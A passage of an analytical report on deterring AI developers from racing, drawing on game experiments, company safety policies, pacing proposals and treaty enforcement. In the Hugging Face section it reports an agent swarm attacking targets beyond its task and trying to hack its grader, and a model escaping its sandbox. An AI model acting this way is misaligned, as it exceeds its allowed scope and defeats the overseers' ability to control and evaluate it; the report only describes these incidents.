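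A separate test of how willing people were to gamble also did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. In a regression that held race position and other factors constant, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each further step behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of an unsafe move. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. All these results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and they show only associations.

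The unsafe replies could be punishment or attempts to catch up, and the motive cannot be determined from the choices alone. An unsafe move earned a player 1.4 more points in the round, whatever the rival did, and moved the player half a step further, so participants could not hurt a rival without also helping themselves. If catching up explained everything, the rival's last move should matter little once the analysis accounts for the gap between the players, and it should matter less to players who are ahead. It still mattered a good deal after accounting for the gap, and there was no clear sign that it mattered less to players who were ahead.

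This looks more like reciprocity than simply trying to catch up, but self-protection could produce the same pattern. A player who has just seen an unsafe move may expect another and go faster to avoid being overtaken. The motive may not matter for deterrence, since the rival faces a faster competitor either way. It matters more for forgiveness, because a player who only wants to stay level has a reason to stop once the gap has closed.

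The threat of an unsafe reply did not deter unsafe moves very much. Two players who were always unsafe could expect about 27 points each when the maximum risk was 60% and 7 when it was 90%, compared with 59 each for two players who were always safe. In the paper's simplified game with four strategies, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90%. Participants still chose the unsafe move more than half the time.

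The experiment cannot show whether people would retaliate if retaliation endangered everyone, since a player's unsafe moves put only that player's own earnings at risk. In the theory, the threat to race could be empty because the danger was shared.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models. Each model supplied 60 player histories, which the researchers compared with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the models differed far more from one another than the risk treatments did in the human data:

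| Player | Unsafe moves |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Two players can have similar average rates but respond differently to a rival. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate, but in a statistical model that predicted players' choices, the opponent's last move accounted for only 7% of the weight for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 48% for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.

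Claude Opus 5, at 43%, also seems to retaliate. But Pham and colleagues explain that both the model and its opponent were unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. The 43% is therefore misleading, because the opponent's last move merely indicated which treatment they were in.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among humans, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. It is also uncertain how well the models followed the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report the same check for the seven models in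 the comparison, so those models' moves are weak evidence about deliberate punishment.

### When punishing has its own price

In the race experiments, players could punish only by taking an action that also benefited them. Economists have separated punishment from personal gain in public goods games. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 units and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6. After seeing the contributions, players can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

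In *Cooperation and Punishment* (2000), Fehr and Gächter compared 10 groups that stayed together with 18 whose members changed every period. Each group played ten periods in which players could punish each other and ten in which they couldn't. Contributions rose with punishment and declined without it. In 2002, Fehr and Gächter ran six rounds of each kind, and no two players met more than once. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Players still punished low contributors, even though only strangers would benefit if those contributors gave more later. Fehr and Gächter attributed this largely to anger.

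*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that when Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak later hid information from players until the end of the experiment, it made no significant difference to how much people punished. People will therefore sometimes carry out a threat that a calculating player would drop. The leaders of an AI company may feel the same anger, but they usually have to justify an expensive response to a board and investors. The groups that stayed together are the closer comparison, since a few large developers meet repeatedly.

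Second-order free riding was also less common than theory suggests. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* found that people inclined to free ride on contributions punished low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators did. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten played in succession and passed on advice, and no member could deter a free rider alone. Nearly everyone punished when it was free. When it cost one cent, punishment in one series disappeared by the fourth group, then recovered and settled at about five people in ten. A one-cent price tests willingness to act, but the result is weak evidence of whether a company would give up a valuable contract.

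Punishment has less favourable results in games between two players. In 2008, Dreber and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. The option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most tended not to use it.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that Dreber and colleagues' design made punishment an alternative to cooperation instead of a separate step after it. Two players can also discipline each other by withdrawing cooperation, so they have little need for a separate punishment. In larger groups, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the other cooperators. The result is therefore limited evidence about an industry with more than two serious competitors.

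Targets of punishment may also retaliate. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues gave one player in each pair more power to punish. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well did not help further, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, notes that most studies with favourable results prevented the target from retaliating. It also reports signs that journals have favoured positive findings. An AI company accused by a rival can easily accuse that rival in return, so experiments without retaliation probably make targeted penalties look more effective than they would be in practice.

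Some players even punish those who contribute most. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) found that this undermined cooperation among players in southern Europe in the usual public goods game. Punishment still worked in a version where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received. There, people punished less, contributed more and ended up better off. An AI race resembles that version if the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is.

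Errors make punishment less effective. *The cost of noise* tested punishment whose effects were partly random. Players spent more on punishing and punished cooperators more often, but cooperation did not increase. Most laboratory games show each player's contribution exactly, whereas AI developers often have to guess what their rivals have done.

Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured how the effect of punishment depends on the design of a public goods game. They varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Punishment was more effective in longer games, and how much more depended on whether the players could communicate.

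Leading AI developers can communicate and expect to keep competing, but laboratory experiments can't show how much they would lose by punishing each other. Players know before they act that giving up one unit will take three from the target, whereas a company considering a public accusation or the end of a partnership has to guess how much each side will lose.

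## What AI companies say they will do when a rival lowers its standards

Several policies published by AI companies make a developer's conduct depend on what its competitors do, like a conditional strategy in a repeated game. Whether such a policy can deter a competitor depends on its exact wording, especially on what triggers the response and who decides that the trigger has occurred.

### A promise to help a careful rival

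In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's charter offered rivals a reward for care. OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to success and start helping it, but would go on competing with a careless one. This could influence rivals only if they expected OpenAI to keep its promise, and they had reasons for doubt. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project was safety-conscious and how close it was. It would also have to give up while it could still hope to win, since a rival with a 55% chance of success in two years has a 45% chance of failing in that time. The charter also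 said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. By April 2026 the promise was no longer in the company's principles (Euronews, 2026). That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, and no rival is known to have become more careful in the hope that it would.

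### A right to relax safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with the opposite kind of rival. It covers AI capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

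Another developer might build or release a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

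When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement in the announcement that "we may adjust our requirements." The announcement then listed conditions that make this provision much narrower than a plan to match whatever a rival does.

The conditions also make the clause a poor threat. If safeguards delay a release by six months and a rival skips them entirely, OpenAI could shorten its own delay but not eliminate it, so the rival would keep part of its lead. The first condition also rules out relaxing safeguards where that would add much danger. This protects the public, but it gives the most reckless rival the least to fear. The clause makes more sense as self-defence, since it lets OpenAI avoid losing customers to a less careful product when its own restraint no longer achieves much.

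OpenAI's clause could still become an excuse for weakening safeguards. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of severe harm to 2%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.2 percentage points. That addition may not look meaningful next to 2%, but if five developers reason this way and each add as much, the total rises to 3%. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards once the rival has fixed its own.

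Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions for a formal adjustment, including the public acknowledgement, do not apply to this ordinary assessment. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release decision without anyone outside OpenAI hearing about it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

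No rival is known to have strengthened its safeguards because of the clause. OpenAI still uses the framework alongside its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly for European law.

### Anthropic's conditional pauses

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This promise did not depend on what its rivals did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

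The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

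Anthropic replaced the old promise with two commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

Under the first commitment, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their level of protection, and delay if it has to. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to adopt a rival's safeguards if they are better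 and affordable, which does not necessarily involve any delay.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if a single close competitor is careless, even if every other competitor is careful. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, so a careless rival releases it from the obligation to delay but does not commit it to race.

The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has lowered its standards before it may relax its own safeguards, so they stay in place when it is unsure. Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Since developers can rarely see what happens inside one another's companies, Anthropic will often have no obligation to match them.

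In theory, the change could still have made Anthropic better at deterring others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an unconditional promise to go slowly gives a rival a reason to race when the danger is within a certain range. Under the new policy, a rival that cuts corners can no longer count on Anthropic holding back. But the policy functions mainly as self-defence. Anthropic does not present it as a punishment, and a competitor that improves its safety work restores Anthropic's obligation to hold back only if all the others improve too.

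Critics have more reason to call the timing an excuse, because Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause before any rival had forced it to. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement, which called the company unsafe in November 2026, cited this decision. Anthropic can reply that a promise it expected to break under pressure would have protected nobody. That is a fair point about credibility, but it also implies that outsiders should have discounted the original promise.

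No competitor is known to have slowed down or tightened its safeguards in response to the February change. There is better evidence that companies copy one another without any threat. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and in another that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

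### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance.

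Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

None of the responses that followed resembles grim trigger. Amodei argued that treating the attack as one company's failure would be a mistake, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to them. This approach made cooperation easier but also took the blame off OpenAI. An accident does not by itself prove corner-cutting, and a developer that punished every accident would discourage others from reporting theirs.

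Rivals may also have had little room to retaliate. A company can threaten to race only if it is holding back in some way, and before the autumn of 2026 the leading companies had not agreed on any restraint.

OpenAI was the first company reported to slow down. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after one of its own unreleased models escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By September 11, Altman had told staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). By then, OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra and closed new sign-ups for its $200 subscription because demand for the model was straining its computers.

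Amodei published his plan the following weekend. Altman backed the idea of pacing and accepted that it would have drawbacks, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably. Anthropic's immediate step was to admit outside evaluators, which did not slow its development. It did not announce a delay until November 30, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

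Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve its alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei denied responding to a specific security incident. So although the Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down, it does not show that one company changed its speed because another threatened it.

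### Amodei's two plans

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is for each leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators, who might come from an organisation such as METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

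In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, and subscribers have already sued several developers over their public support for slowing down. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, even though such agreements are hard to verify. Employees of several AI companies had made a similar request in July, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (Fortune, 2026).

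Amodei hoped that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He also argued that developers could coordinate their pace without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company that slows down alone could lose that advantage.

In November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps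 across the industry.

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters for a proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would still be needed once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the time Amodei wanted to gain. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

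The short wait may be more useful as a trial of whether a company can keep and verify such a rule. It is not a punishment, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on similar restraint by others. Investors did not seem to mind the wait, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

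### Limits that move with safety

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure this earlier in November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

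Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. Better prediction lowers both. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit would set a minimum loss.

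Davidmanheim objects that these numbers are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If the first divides the passage into 140 tokens and the second into 180, their losses are 0.71 and 0.56, and only the second has passed Pachocki's range. Developers could remove this distortion by measuring the loss per character on the same text.

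On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

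Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related point in Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

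Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but they depend on more tests and more judgement, so a developer accused of crossing a limit has more to dispute.

### Detection and consequences

A breach would be more likely to be discovered under some proposals than others. Where a proposal doesn't settle this, the table gives an inference.

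| Proposal | Who could detect a breach | How fast | What would happen to the offender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | During development, if access is complete | An incident report, and any sanction that others then impose |
| Coordination among democracies | Evaluators or regulators in each company | During development, if every company admits them | Whatever penalty governments enact |
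| Global coordination | Governments | Perhaps only after a release or an accident | No automatic penalty |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Evaluators or auditors with access to records of internal use | During the waiting period | A legal penalty, if the law includes one |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its staff and embedded evaluators | Within days | Damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI's limits on loss | The developer, unless outsiders can repeat the measurement | During pretraining | No named penalty; others might abandon the limit |
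| Kaplan's additional measures | The developer or outside testers | During or soon after training | No named penalty |

Embedded evaluators do the most to shorten the detection lag, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can determine whether a threat works. But this helps rivals only if the evaluators are allowed to share what they learn. Anthropic's policy lets external reviewers of its risk reports publish criticism of the company, but not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. Embedded evaluators would need a similar rule that protects trade secrets but lets them tell competitors when a company has broken a commitment.

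Evaluators at Anthropic also cannot detect a breach at OpenAI. One company's openness may reassure its competitors, but it does not help that company punish them. The international step is even weaker. Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting incidents, but it depends on what each government knows and chooses to report. He also wants the United States to maintain its export controls on China. Controls that stay in place whether or not China complies do not penalize a breach. To turn them into an incentive, the United States would have to promise China that it will relax them if it complies.

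### Companies that write their own rules

All of these proposals come from companies the rules would govern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could propose rules that look strict but preserve its lead.

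In his second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. In its policy, Anthropic also favours oversight by third parties, who would decide which safety arguments are adequate and should avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily.

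Some of the proposed limits would also restrict the leader most. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower under the same rule could catch up without waiting. A shared ceiling on capability would stop the most advanced company first. These effects are evidence against the suspicion that the rules exist only to protect whoever is ahead.

Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability, but he thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are badly inadequate. He also thinks that by competing at the frontier to spread them, the company encourages others to race. Rules based on those practices could permit too much danger even if perfectly enforced.

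The choice of measure gives companies a subtler advantage. A limit on loss per token would bind an Anthropic model earlier than an equally capable OpenAI model, only because Anthropic's model divides up text differently. A limit on loss alone would favour whichever company gains most from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objections may be correct and also suit his employer, as may Pachocki's proposal. An outside body could choose the test text and repeat the measurements, but the companies now control the access it would need.

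## Environmental and arms treaties that faced the same problem

No world government enforces treaties, so the countries that sign one have to punish violators themselves. If one country breaks an agreement to cut pollution, the obvious punishment is for the others to pollute more, but that harms them too, as retaliation by racing does. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calculated how many countries such a threat can keep in an agreement.

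### Why large agreements fail

In Barrett's model, N identical countries decide in every round whether to limit their pollution. In the simplest version, doing so costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of v. Because c is larger than v, each country would rather let the others limit theirs. But c is smaller than Nv, so if every country limits its pollution, each gains Nv − c.

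Grim trigger could sustain this outcome among any number of countries, if they are patient enough. But Barrett assumes that diplomats can meet after a breach and renegotiate, so the punishers must also prefer, as a group, to carry out the punishment rather than renegotiate. He therefore uses a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which the offender must limit its pollution alone for as many rounds as it cheated, while all the others pollute.

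In a penalty round, each punisher gets v from the offender's efforts and pays nothing. If the punishers forgave the offender, each would get Nv − c. They prefer to punish only if

v ≥ Nv − c, and so N ≤ 1 + c/v.

If v is 3 and c is 4, the limit is about 2.3, so the threat works for two countries but not for three, because with three each punisher would get 3 by carrying out the penalty and 5 by forgiving. If v is 1 and c is 149, the threat can work for 150 countries.

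However, full cooperation among those 150 countries is worth only 1 point to each. With v at 3 and c at 4, it would be worth 446 points to each, and the threat could not sustain it. The more the members gain from cooperating, the more they lose by suspending cooperation to punish another member. Barrett concludes that this threat can sustain an agreement among all the world's countries only when they gain little from cooperating.

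Having fewer countries do the punishing does not help. A country that keeps limiting its pollution while others punish still pays for its own cuts but loses the benefit of theirs, so it wants the punishment to end. Barrett shows that sharing the gains among the countries on the punishing side does not raise the limit either.

In a second version of the model, countries always keep the treaties they sign, but they can refuse to sign. With five countries and the same values of 3 and 4, only two sign. They get 2 points each, while the three outsiders contribute nothing and get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get 5 instead of 6, so none wants to join. A pacing agreement among AI developers could also fail because too few join, even if every member complies.

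Even the few leading AI developers may be too many for the threat of retaliation to restrain them all. For five identical developers, Barrett's formula requires the cost of restraint to be at least four times the benefit that one developer's restraint gives each of them. Restraint is not worth having if the cost is more than five times that benefit, so all five could rely on the threat only within a narrow range. A smaller group might still restrain itself while the others race, but Barrett says little about partial cooperation.

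### A penalty that the punisher wants to collect

In Barrett's model, a penalty like Getting-Even can always work if there are only two players and they are patient enough. Farrell and Maskin had already shown that two patient players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain any feasible result that gives both of them more than permanent mutual defection, even if they can renegotiate. The developers' original payoff table illustrates this. Each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

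Suppose A cuts corners for one round and B finds out at once. In the next round, A has to stay careful while B goes fast. Then both return to careful work.

| Round | A's payoff if it never breaches | A's payoff if it breaches and accepts the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 and later | 3 | 3 |

The two paths are the same from the third round on, so only the first two rounds matter. A does at least as well by never breaching if

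3 + 3d ≥ 5 + 0, and so d ≥ 2/3.

A must also be willing to accept the penalty. If it goes fast again in the penalty round, both developers race and A gets 1. The penalty then starts again, so A gets 0 in the following round instead of 3. Accepting the penalty is at least as good if

0 + 3d ≥ 1 + 0, and so d ≥ 1/3.

B gets 5 in the penalty round and would get only 3 by forgiving A early, so B has a reason to refuse if A proposes that they overlook the breach. This solves the renegotiation problem, but it requires more patience than grim trigger, which deters a breach when d is at least 1/2.

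The deterrent is also weaker than grim trigger. When d is 0.8, A's future is worth 15 points if it never breaches and 14.6 if it breaches once and accepts the penalty. Under grim trigger, a breach would leave it with 9. A two-round penalty reduces the value of a breach to about 12.7, and A would still accept the penalty.

A short detection lag can make a breach worthwhile. If A cheats for two rounds before B notices, and the penalty also lasts two rounds, A gains 3.6 points from the breach and loses about 3.5 from the penalty. B would have to make the penalty last longer than the breach, and A would have to be patient enough to accept it.

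The penalty still works if two racing developers get −1 each, even though that payoff means neither can credibly threaten to race forever. B now races only while A stays careful, so B still earns 5. A is more willing to accept the penalty because refusing would give it −1.

### Pausing while a rival catches up

For a leading AI developer, accepting this penalty could mean stopping work on its next model until its rival caught up. It would continue its safety work but lose part of its lead and the customers that lead had brought. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also waits for its follower, but here the wait is a penalty for a breach.

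The two companies would have to agree on what counts as catching up. If they compared only released models, the leader could keep developing a better one in secret. An embedded evaluator could check that training had stopped. The pause would also need an end date or a measurable target, since the follower gains from every extra week and might claim it was still behind.

The follower may not have to cut many corners on safety to speed up. If it is moving toward a level of capability that safety researchers already understand, it can adopt tested safeguards, perhaps with the leader's help.

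The follower's burst is dangerous if the leader's breach has already taken its system beyond what safety work can handle. A second system at that level gives criminals another model to steal and misuse, and it could fail in ways that the first would not. The follower could also overshoot and become the new leader. If each fast developer has a 1% chance per round of causing a serious accident, the combined risk from the breach and the penalty is about 2%. If the chance is 10%, the combined risk is 19%, and the penalty accounts for almost half of it.

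A payment could replace the burst of racing. With d at 0.8, a payment of 2.5 points one round after the breach would cancel A's gain. B would get 5.5 points in that round while staying careful, so it would have even less reason to forgive A than if it raced. A might refuse to pay, but developers could deposit money with a third party when they joined the agreement.

Barrett's limit applies to the catch-up penalty when there are more than two developers. If one follower speeds up while the others stay careful, its lack of care harms them and they gain nothing from the punishment. If all the followers speed up, the penalty becomes a race among every developer except the offender.

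### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, bans trade between members and non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them. The ban punishes countries that stay out, and members do not have to damage the ozone layer to enforce it.

Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* why members had a reason to impose the trade ban. Without it, factories could move to countries outside the treaty and sell the same products back to members. The ban prevents this, so it protects members' own efforts while hurting the outsider. Barrett reports that members never had to impose it because the threat was enough.

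The treaty had other advantages, so it is hard to know how much the threat contributed. Protecting the ozone layer was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The companies that made the chemicals were also well placed to sell the substitutes, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may have no substitute to sell. Rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

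The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, relied on offenders to punish themselves. A country that exceeded its emission limit by 100 tonnes would have to make 130 tonnes of additional cuts in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again and postpone the penalty. A developer that pauses to let a rival catch up also punishes itself, but if the developer refuses to pause, the rival can respond by racing, and Kyoto had no comparable backup.

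Barrett contrasts Kyoto with a dispute over steel. In 2002, the United States imposed tariffs that the World Trade Organization found illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. The United States withdrew its steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The European Union could aim its penalty at one country because trade takes place between particular partners, whereas polluting more in retaliation would affect everyone. But Barrett notes that the long wait before the penalty probably made the violation attractive.

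### Tariffs in a simulated climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested how large a trade penalty would have to be to support a climate agreement. Members of the club adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it acts through trade rather than climate policy. He objects that "the punishments punish the punishers" when many countries punish one another by abandoning climate cooperation.

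His model divides the world into 15 regions and covers 44 combinations of a carbon price and a tariff from 0 to 10%. Some of the results are:

| Carbon price per ton of CO2 | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the four tested | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |

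At a carbon price of $100 per ton, even a 10% tariff does not persuade every region to join. Cutting emissions that deeply costs far more, but the same tariff does no more harm to regions that stay out. The penalty also weakens as more regions stay out, because an outsider pays the tariff only on its exports to members.

The penalty is credible because members gain by imposing it, as Nordhaus's figures for the United States show. With a carbon price of $25 and all other high-income countries in the club, the United States would gain $8.2 billion a year by staying out if there were no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. It would lose $15.6 billion from the tariff as an outsider and gain $36.7 billion as a member by imposing it on non-members, so about 70% of the change in its incentives comes from the reward for punishing.

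That reward depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that countries would amend trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation against them. He describes the study as an extended example and warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the trading system. If outsiders charged tariffs in return, members could lose money by punishing them, and each might again leave the punishing to others, which is second-order free riding.

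The simulations suggest that a targeted penalty will deter an AI developer only if the penalty grows with what the developer hopes to gain and enough partners take part. Losing a modest contract will not deter a company that expects to win a decisive lead, and a company that loses one partner may be able to replace it.

### After detection

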